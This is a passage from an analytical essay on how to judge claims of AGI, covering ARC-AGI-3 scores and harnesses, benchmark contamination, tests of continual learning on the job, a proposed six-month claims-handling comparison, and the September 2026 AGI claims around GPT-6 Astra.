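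Showing the model pictures also made a large difference. The official software describes each frame to the model as a grid of numbers, whereas people see colours on a screen. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that this format doesn't hold models back, because a model with a good handmade strategy could solve games through it. Han and colleagues' experiments cast some doubt on that. When they gave GPT-5.6 Sol images and otherwise kept the official software, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 47.3%. A continuous conversation, longer time limits and two note files raised it to 70.1%. Letting the model look back at any earlier frame raised it to 94.1%, and adding a tool for reading exact colours raised it to 99.0%. With all these changes, number grids worked about as well as pictures, so the format seems to matter most when the model has a poor memory of the game.

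Sol was available in July, when its official score was 7.8%. The low score was evidence about the model in that harness, but it was not a limit on what the model could learn.

### Learning from few moves

GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting on the provider's harness, used fewer moves than the median finisher on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation's researchers had expected that machines, even when they solved a game, would need many more moves than people. ARC Prize now reports that once a leading model works out the mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

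Astra did this through in-context learning, and the notes it kept during play give some idea of how. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. One plan was to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and shorten the first to 1.

This is strong evidence that a current model can work out a small set of unfamiliar rules from very few interactions. It is weaker evidence that the model learns better than people do, because the score ignores any reasoning or simulation a machine does between moves. People in the study also earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing for using fewer moves, so it made sense for them to press a key and see what happened. A fairer test would pay people for efficiency.

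People also cost much less per game than Astra. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, and its best run on the standard harness cost about $475 a game. ARC Prize estimates that it paid people $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. If 42% of attempts succeed, as on the public games, that comes to about $35 per solved game including the bonus, or about a tenth of what Astra's cheaper run cost per game.

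ARC Prize also prices the electricity that a brain uses at 0.067 cents per game. That isn't comparable with the $342 a customer pays, which has to cover chips and staff as well as power. The cost of machine play is falling fast. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where anyone can report their own scores, includes a system that scored 99.0% on the 25 public games for $400 in July 2026. That is $16 a game, less than the human cost per solved game. But the public games are easier, and the system's developers could study them beforehand.

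### How new games become familiar

Keeping test games secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work for the older puzzles. A model writes new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, almost every puzzle in the private set would resemble one it had practised, so the model would need to learn very little during the test.

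There are signs that models have trained on such puzzles. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor these codes, yet the model used the correct colours for both numbers in its reasoning. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, though it may have picked this up from the web without Google intending it. OpenAI had earlier used ARC puzzles deliberately. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* states that the o3 system it tested in 2024 had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

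The evidence on ARC-AGI-3 is more ambiguous. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, was developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that score with the model's result on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning maintains. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over the earlier Opus 4.8 and statistically tied with two other models. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, but on a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that kind of game, but adds that his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

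Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad result on an unusual game might be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later said that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness too, though they were far smaller. The most likely explanation is a mixture of better general reasoning and practice on similar games. Only the companies know how much each contributed, so a judge should ask them whether they trained on ARC-AGI-3, imitations of it or other similar puzzle games.

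Scores on the 25 public games deserve the least trust. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Schema's 99.2% and VISTA's 99.0% are also scores on public games. Neither system replays solutions, but these scores can't show how well either would do on games its designers had never seen.

The competition on the private games shows that specialised preparation can produce high scores. According to Faisal, a team called Tufa Labs won in December 2026 with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. That is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard harness, though on a different set of private games. The team knew it was entering a contest on ARC-AGI-3 games, whereas the foundation wants its official results to show how models perform without special preparation.

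#### What players bring from other games

Dubey's experiment with altered games showed that people don't start from nothing either. Someone who has played video games expects levels to get harder and assumes that a shrinking bar is a bad sign, and the participants in San Francisco surely differed in how much they had played. The foundation could ask people how often they play and group the scores by their answers.

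Experience can also mislead. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1% in spring 2026. The models repeatedly mistook new games for Tetris, Pong, Sokoban and other classics. GPT-5.5 guessed that ls20, a key-matching game, was Breakout, and wasted its moves on a paddle and bricks that weren't there. Nobody can remove everything else the players know, so "new to both sides" can only mean that neither side has practised these particular rules.

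### Other tests with unfamiliar games

A model that had only practised ARC-style games should do much worse on other kinds. Zeng and colleagues tested this with DiG-bench, a set of text games released in August 2026. The screen shows short strings of letters, numbers and symbols, and the player has to discover the rules and how to win. In one game, the player first asks whether strings of their choice satisfy a hidden rule, then classifies new strings, losing a life for each wrong answer.

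GPT-6 Astra became available only weeks after DiG-bench, so OpenAI had little time to train it on these games. With a basic harness, it won 19 of the 21 public games at its highest reasoning setting, 16 at the next and 11 at medium. Schema raised these totals to 21, 20 and 19. These results support the view that Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 reflects more than practice on that format. The comparison with people is weak, though, because knowing that at least one person solved each game on the first attempt doesn't tell us how an ordinary player would do.

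MazeBench sets a higher human standard and lasts longer. Players explore a maze and collect gems over tens of thousands of moves. With the Schema harness, Astra collected as many gems as the median of the 50 best human players. The harness mattered here because the model had to keep what it learned usable over so many moves.

AI GameStore is a collection of browser games with human scores. Han and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with the VISTA harness on ten of them, and it beat the human median. The same model did much worse with a minimal harness. With VISTA, it also beat novice players on 34 games from another collection, GameWorld. Browser games are probably more familiar to both people and models than ARC-AGI-3 is, so these results are weaker evidence about learning from scratch. But they show that a harness first tried on ARC-AGI-3 can help with quite different games.

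None of these tests stays new for long. Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, but the score on ARC-AGI-3 reached 99.9% less than six months after its launch. A judge should prefer unpublished games made after the model's training ended. Several small sets by different designers would be better than one large set, because a developer can't easily prepare for every designer's style.

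### Why a full score is no proof of AGI

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra reached 99.9%. Its main reason is that the games have a narrow format. Their rules are fixed, the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. Real work often lacks all three features. A new manager, for example, has to deal with unclear goals and with colleagues who change their minds.

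The foundation defines AGI as learning any skill as efficiently as a human, but its test of learning efficiency covers only one kind of game. Failing the test can refute a claim to learn everything people learn, if the harness was fair, while passing removes one objection and leaves the other skills untested. The foundation was therefore consistent when it declined to accept the result as proof of AGI, although critics could accuse it of changing its standard. It has also been open about replacing its tests, describing the gap between AI and people as a moving target that needs new versions. Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

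The games are also short. People who solved one took a median of 8.1 minutes, and nothing they learned had to be useful the next day.

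## Test whether learning lasts and builds up, as it does in a new job

Someone who solves an unfamiliar game in eight minutes can work out a few rules quickly, but an employer also needs to know whether they will remember what they learn and build on it. In a new bookkeeper's first week, for example, a colleague might send back an invoice because the firm records delivery charges separately. The bookkeeper has to understand the correction and still apply it months later without looking it up. Ideally, the bookkeeper also realises that the same reasoning covers customs duties. Over time this kind of learning makes a large difference, as METR found when it compared a software project's maintainers with skilled newcomers.

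Short puzzles are a poor way to test whether a machine's learning lasts and builds up, because even people show little sign of this when solving them. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), participants had two hours to solve up to 75 ARC puzzles in random order. They got faster but slightly less accurate, and there was no sign that earlier puzzles helped them get later ones right.

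### Patel's argument from the saxophone

In a June 2025 essay, Patel argued that models lack this kind of learning (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them 5 out of 10 at these tasks, but his main complaint was that they never got better. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

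Patel compared the way users teach a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. Normally a child blows into the instrument, listens and adjusts. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having practised. Patel says no child will learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, yet users have no other way to teach a model.

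Patel accepted that models learn within a session. After he had rejected and rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, a model would start making good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. Some software replaces a long session with a summary so that work can continue. Patel found that his coding assistant would then undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it. He put even odds on AI learning any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032. For example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would.

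The models Patel tried are now old, and current ones may tidy a transcript well at the first attempt. That wouldn't answer his complaint, which was about improvement. His saxophone example is a weaker part of the argument. Playing the saxophone depends on coordinating ear, breath and fingers, which is hard to put into words, whereas an instruction like "record delivery charges separately" is easy to write down. The students in his example are also beginners, while a model starts with a lot of skill, more like an experienced saxophonist who can follow a note asking for a quieter second chorus. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for work where people can't fully explain what they have learned, such as choosing a good clip.

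### Why deployed models don't learn by themselves

Dupoux and colleagues trace the problem to how developers build models. They write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed, and that learning is "outsourced" to experts, who have to collect new data and rebuild the model when conditions change. They argue that a larger training set can't solve this because real life keeps changing and producing rare cases.

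Dupoux and colleagues identify three obstacles. The first is that researchers study different kinds of learning separately. Learning from observation (System A) works well with huge amounts of data, but it has no built-in way to select what to look at next and is poor at distinguishing causes from correlations. Learning from action (System B) can discover new solutions but needs many attempts and a clear measure of success. The second obstacle is that engineers decide what a model learns from and when. Dupoux and colleagues would give that job to a controller inside the system (System M). The third is that nobody has an effective way to build such a system at scale. They suggest a method modelled on evolution, in which an outer process adjusts the controller and the starting state of the other two systems.

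A good trainee bookkeeper watches a colleague, tries an invoice and knows when to stop and ask, all without being told. Dupoux and colleagues offer only a high-level roadmap for a machine that could do the same. Their phrase "essentially nothing", describing how much a model learns after deployment, is right about the model's weights but too strong for a complete product, which can carry text from one task to the next.

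### What a model can keep

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test built around professional work, describes both kinds of learning in one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the system keeps outside them, and e is new experience. U is the procedure that turns these into new weights θ′ and a new outside store s′. In most deployed products the weights don't change (θ′ = θ), so anything the system learns has to be in s′.

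| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long input | The full record, word for word | The oldest material, once the input is full | The model relies too much on recent events |
| Summaries and notes | Conclusions in a short form | The evidence and often the reasons | An early mistake becomes a fixed rule |
| External memory, such as a searchable database or files of instructions | Far more than fits in the input | Anything the search doesn't find | Outdated entries mislead the model |
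| Further training | Skill that needs no looking up | Sometimes older skills | It needs suitable data and feedback, and usually engineers |

The notes a system keeps can mislead it. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, describe a system that rewrote its own instructions after each round of GemForge, a game in which players combine ingredients to make gems. It had tried one advanced combination, jade with opal, and produced only slag. By the fifth round, its instructions ruled out whole classes of combinations it had never tried, and it finished with 83 of a possible 791 points. A full record would have shown that the rule was based on a single failure.

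Full records may not always be better. In the same study, the model Kimi K3 averaged 48 points per round with a full record and about 40 with lists of lessons drawn from earlier rounds. But Claude Opus 5 did slightly better with the system that rewrites its instructions (51 points) than with the full record (48).

In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 related tasks in each of several fields, with feedback after each task. In law, finance and healthcare, two models averaged about 0.47 out of 1 when they started every task afresh. Keeping the earlier tasks and feedback in their input raised the average to about 0.57, and so did maintaining files of reusable instructions.

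*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for office work, reports that further training raised one large model's score from 16.11% to 27.29% on tasks held back from training. But a network trained on something new can lose what it learned before, a problem researchers have known about since 1989.

### Measuring the gain from experience

A rising score doesn't prove that a system is learning, because later tasks may simply be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice on the same tasks, with and without memory of the earlier ones. They measured

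gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves with memory, so a system that starts with a high score isn't penalised for having less room to improve. If a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%.

One of the six task series consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has obscure table names and stores prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores more by using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

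The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the input, had an average gain of 25.4% across the six series. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history, 20.2% with a searchable memory and only 7.8% with a notepad. Systems often held on to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them. Experts checked that the tasks were realistic and learnable but didn't take the test themselves, so there is no human gain to compare with these figures.

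#### A comparison with students

Li and colleagues wrote 20 text games with hidden and often odd rules and tested people on them. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game for five rounds, or ten rounds for the five hardest games. The table shows scores on a scale where 100 is the best known or estimated result. The last column compares the first few rounds with the last few.

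| Player | Best round | Average round | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode, an open-source alternative | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people beat the best system, but the first row combines the results of the highest scorer in each game, picked afterwards, whereas a system's figure averages its runs. Opus 5 improved more than twice as much as the average student. The conditions weren't equal, because the students couldn't use code, while some systems wrote programs to work out the rules. Even so, this is good evidence that current systems can learn from experience over several rounds at least as well as ordinary people.

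The improvement depended on memory. In a simpler setup, Opus 5 gained 11.4 points with a full record of earlier rounds and lost 5.1 without one. In half the games, the characters or layout changed each round while the rules stayed the same, so players had to transfer what they had learned. Opus 5 still improved by 3.5 points per round in these games, compared with 4.1 in a version that never changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 2.2 points per round, compared with 4.9 in the unchanging version.

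In an earlier study, *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025), all eight human players gained more over 20 rounds of Twenty Questions than the best model did. The average person seems to have since lost that advantage over short series of games, though the tasks differ between studies and eight people is a tiny sample.

#### Tests that resemble jobs

Game rounds are still very different from a job. *Continual Learning Exam* comes closer, with 120 series of five assignments in 89 professional roles. In one series, a chip engineer reviews possible upgrades to a processor design, investigates a faulty counter, adapts fixes for the old design, checks the processor's security and writes a notice of known faults for customers. Each assignment uses results from earlier ones. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series, even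 with feedback and a second attempt after a failure.

These figures don't show how much of the failure is due to poor learning. A submission has to meet every item on a checklist, 27 on average, and failing one assignment means failing the rest of the series. An excellent learner could therefore score zero by missing one item on the first assignment. The researchers didn't test systems that had lost their memory between series, though they acknowledge that this comparison would show what retained knowledge contributes. They also don't report scores for people.

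*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) adds simulated colleagues. The assignment leaves out passwords, manuals and spoken instructions, so the system has to look for them or ask. The best of the ten models, GLM-5, completed 45% of the tasks. All of these tests are much shorter than the months it takes a person to settle into a job.

### Notes, ready-made skills and retraining

A largely correct reply to Patel is that notes may be enough, since people rely on them too. The bookkeeper would be allowed a notebook, and the benchmarks show that models improve by using text alone. It is uncertain whether this continues for months, when the notes no longer fit in the model's input and the system has to choose what to keep. A model in a new session is like a new employee reading a predecessor's handover notes, which often leave out things the predecessor no longer noticed. A judge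 can let the system keep any notes and check whether its work after six months is as good as an experienced colleague's.

Another reply is that a model with the right skills doesn't need to learn on the job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented below Patel's essay that for many useful tasks something other than learning on the job was holding AI back. If a system does better on its first day than experienced staff, an employer has little reason to care how fast it improves. But first-day performance is evidence of what a system can already do, not of how well it learns. In Li and colleagues' comparison of models in OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest scores but Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most. Some knowledge also can't be in any model beforehand, such as a rule the firm adopted after the model was trained.

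The third reply is that the learner is the developer's whole retraining cycle. Another commenter, who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, expected companies to train models further on data from real jobs, weekly at first and eventually daily. Patel himself pointed out that copies of a model could pool what they learn, so one AI would in effect be learning every job at once.

The cycle can reasonably be called a learner, but it should then be compared with a profession or a large firm rather than one new employee. Professions and firms also learn over the years, and they know far more than any one member. The cycle includes the engineers who choose the data and the experts who write and mark examples, so a judge should count their work. A company should state whether its claim is about the cycle or a single copy, and it shouldn't combine the cycle's learning with the copy's price and speed.

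### A six-month test

Suppose a firm that rents out laboratory equipment needs someone to settle damage claims under its own unusual rules. A judge could use this job to compare people with an AI system as follows.

1. The firm hires 20 graduates who have never handled claims. One or two wouldn't be enough, because people learn very differently. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median player solved nine of ten new games. Yet in a game that required systematic testing of combinations, 25% of people were about as efficient as the researchers' model and 40% made little progress.
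2. The company supplies several copies of its system, each with its own memory. Another copy goes back to its starting state every Monday, to show how well the system does without learning.
3. Everyone gets the same manual and the same number of hours with a mentor, who answers questions and corrects work in writing without knowing who did it.
4. Everyone can study a few dozen solved cases first. *AutoOnboarder* (2026), which describes a system for preparing AI agents for new work, uses this many and keeps the test cases on a separate machine so that they can't leak.
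5. Each week brings 100 new cases. The judge records how many each participant gets right, how long they take and how much help they need.
6. A correction from week 2 doesn't matter again until week 12, which tests retention. In week 15 the firm changes a rule, which tests whether people and systems can drop outdated knowledge.
7. In week 27 everyone moves to a sister firm that shares half of the rules. New people and fresh copies of the system start there too, so the judge can see how much the first job helped.

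The judge should also decide beforehand whether the company may replace the model during the test. A lot can change in six months, and OpenAI replaced its leading model twice between July and November 2026. If the claim is about one deployed system, a new version should count as a new employee who inherits the old one's notes. If the claim is about the retraining cycle, the replacement is part of the test.

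#### Two curves that cross

In invented results for the first job, after t weeks the people get 95 − 75 × e^(−t/8) cases right out of 100, and the system gets 80 − 20 × e^(−t/2). The people start at 20 and slowly approach 95, while the system starts at 60 and quickly approaches 80. The copy without memory stays at 60.

The last two columns divide the improvement by the room for improvement, as Asawa and colleagues do, but measure both from the starting score instead of from a run without memory. By week 4, for example, the system has gained 17 of a possible 40 points, or 43%.

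| Time on the job | People | System | Share of possible gain, people | Share of possible gain, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 60 | – | – |
| 1 week | 29 | 68 | 11% | 20% |
| 4 weeks | 50 | 77 | 37% | 43% |
| 13 weeks | 80 | 80 | 75% | 50% |
| 26 weeks | 92 | 80 | 90% | 50% |

A test that stopped after a month would show the system doing better work than the people and making more of its opportunity to learn. After three months the two are level, and after six the people are clearly ahead on both measures. Someone who saw only the first month might expect the system to keep its lead, although it has almost stopped improving by then. So the judge should set the length of the test in advance and report how fast each side is still improving at the end.

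The result also depends on whether we measure total or weekly performance. Over the 26 weeks, the system gets about 2,040 cases right and the average person about 1,890. The people do better work from week 13 but don't catch up in total until about week 37. An employer who needs someone for six months should prefer the system if the costs are equal, but one filling a permanent position should prefer the people unless it can replace the system with a better one.

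The changed job can alter the conclusion again. Suppose new people score 20 at the sister firm and fresh copies of the system score 60, as before. If the experienced people start at 50 and the experienced system at 62, the system still does better work on the first day, but experience from the first job raised the people's starting score by 30 points and the system's by only 2.

#### Curves from real experiments

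*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar crossing in programming contests that last 10 to 14 days, in which contestants submit programs for one open-ended problem and keep improving them. Liu and colleagues gave an old contest problem to systems based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 and rated their work for up to 72 hours. The systems improved fast and then levelled off, while the top ten human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them.

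Researchers used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, to tell learning from repeated guessing. Suppose one program keeps the best of n independent attempts and another keeps the best of m. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first program's odds of winning are n to m, and the difference in rating is 400 × log₁₀(n/m). Making ten times as many attempts adds 400 points even without learning. On a wider set of problems, several AI systems at first gained more than 400 points from ten times as much computing. With the largest budgets, all of them gained less than 400, so new independent attempts would have helped more than continuing. One experiment that also updated a model's weights during the task showed a similar slowdown.

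The choice of people makes the humans look better in this comparison. They are among the best contestants, and choosing people who finished near the top favours those who improved late. The contest is also a single problem, not a job, and the systems are older than GPT-6 Astra. The result shows that an early lead can disappear, but not that an ordinary employee would overtake a current system.

When a test stops can affect the result even when both sides are machines. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five AI systems series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. They compared systems that kept their experience with copies that started from scratch on every problem. The experienced systems led by an average of 24.0 points out of 100 after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 at the deadline. Experience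 had made them faster but had hardly improved their final answers, though the bookkeeper's employer would still find that speed worth paying for.

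## Apply the steps to the AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within three days, the company's president and the head of its main chip supplier both said that AGI was here. News reports shortened their remarks and sometimes mixed them up, so it's worth checking what each man said before judging the claim.

### What Brockman and Huang said

At a press briefing on launch day, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he suggested people might one day see Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival.

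He also hedged, leaving readers to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. An earlier agreement with Microsoft had depended on the term.

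Brockman gave no definition at the briefing, but his other remarks suggest two, both about what an AI can do. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said in spring 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" and described an AI that could do almost any intellectual task people use a computer for. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that at the launch he connected the AGI era with Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person would.

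Brockman talked about learning in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. Asked whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously, he replied that the real question is whether a system can learn from you and adapt to your needs. He considers it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing notes on a scratchpad. He was less definite about Astra in that interview, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

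Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the claim without qualification. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X on 6 September, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He congratulated OpenAI, noted that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and said that 400,000 more were coming. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre, who had called its Texas location "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, which gives Huang an interest in the claim but doesn't make him wrong. However, the only evidence in his post was the size of the training run, which is a measure of what OpenAI put into the model and doesn't show what the model can do or learn.

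Huang had made a similar claim in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and asked when it would arrive. "I think it's now," Huang said, but he pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last, as Jacobs (2026) recounts in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*. Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Someone could at least test Fridman's definition, although almost no human would pass. TechSpot reported that Huang called AGI a senseless milestone on an earnings call in August, so it's hard to tell which standard he had in mind in September.

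OpenAI's launch posts cited benchmark results and didn't mention AGI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also said it was "sort of" here, according to Information Age. So the September claim consists of one executive's personal opinion and a supplier's flat assertion, with no formal finding from OpenAI.

### Astra's results beside the older tests

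On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review of the two men's claims. The society points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed. It mistakenly cites the Stratechery interview for Brockman's "we're there", a phrase that isn't in the transcript.

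The scores the review collected are very uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The review gives no human scores for comparison, so we can't tell whether an experienced office worker would score above or below 41.4% on AutomationBench. But the mathematics result clearly exceeds what most people could do after any amount of study.

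The review relies on earlier GPT models for the two oldest kinds of test, Turing's Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test. In the Imitation Game, a judge types to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by producing something its designers can't explain from the way they built it. In 2025 researchers ran five-minute Imitation Game conversations with GPT-4.5, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* A newer model would probably converse at least as well, but that is an inference, and five minutes of conversation reveals little about learning.

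The AGI Society adds that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other dimensions researchers have proposed. Its list of tests includes the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A judge who cares only about mental work can ignore that test, but would find it harder to ignore two others. In the Robot Student Test, a machine takes university courses alongside people and earns a degree. The Nilsson Employment Test measures how many human jobs a machine can do. The launch scores are a poor substitute for testing either learning or job performance.

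The review also assesses Astra separately from OpenAI's other systems. Days after the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had translated it into formal language and verified it. Only the translation and verification count as evidence of Astra's abilities. Adding together the abilities of several models would create the same kind of composite as a radiologist who is also a tax lawyer.

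### The academic case from February

The claim that AGI already exists predates Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued for it in their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They assume that people have general intelligence and set aside LeCun's view that nobody does. They also treat general intelligence as a matter of degree. Since no individual masters every field, they don't require a machine to do so.

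They then look at increasingly demanding evidence, much as we do when we judge people. According to Johnson, the first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert-level work, such as olympiad gold medals and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and his colleagues concluded that models had already reached the first two tiers. The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence that a model other than Astra has reached the third in mathematics.

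Their point about individuals is right, and it rules out any test that requires the skills of every profession at once. But it is a reason to excuse a machine only for lacking things that many people lack. Many adults know no tax law, but an adult who can't use on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday has a serious impairment. Extra skill in mathematics wouldn't make up for that, so the argument still depends on whether the model has the abilities that nearly everyone shares. Judging a machine as we judge people is also risky because skill is a less reliable sign of learning ability in machines than in people.

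Philosophers have also objected to how Chen and his colleagues framed the question. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Edward Feser, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, wants them to establish what intelligence is before looking for it in machines. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes his complaint that their evidence is a "stale appeal to the Turing test", which can't distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation. If Feser is right, no performance could show whether a machine is really intelligent. That may matter for philosophy, but an employer can find out whether a system can learn to settle insurance claims without answering that question.

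The reply that Marcus wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro is more useful for judging these claims because it includes an objection that can be tested. They add that the tasks behind claims of AGI are often well known. A model that had mastered only such tasks should do badly on unfamiliar ones. Astra did well on most of the unfamiliar games that researchers have tested it on, which weakens the objection for short tasks.

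Other researchers would date AGI years earlier or later. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who looks at the tasks a model can attempt, told Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness looks instead at how much experience a model needed. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do, despite having read far less.

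### The critics and their ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he said that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Yet his first reaction to Astra itself was fairly positive. In a post that gleem shared in *On Progress Toward AGI*, an online discussion, Marcus called the model impressive but wanted to know how robust its abilities were. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

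Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This would be the right kind of counterexample, since eight-year-olds have had very little training, but he didn't name one. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney responded to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" by asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to withhold judgement, but it counts equally against confidently denying that Astra is AGI.

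Marcus would like to see Astra attempt ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus pays $2,000 to charity if AI manages eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage pays $20,000 if it doesn't. The second and third columns below are estimates of how people would do.

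| Task | Adult without special training | Someone with training |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Mostly | Yes |
| Do the same for a new novel | Mostly, if they read novels | Yes |
| Write obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times* | No | Good journalists |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Often | Yes |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No | Lawyers |
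| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | No | Very few programmers |
| Write Pulitzer-level books | No | A handful of writers |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | No | A handful of writers |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries | No | A handful of scientists |
| Turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | No | Specialists |

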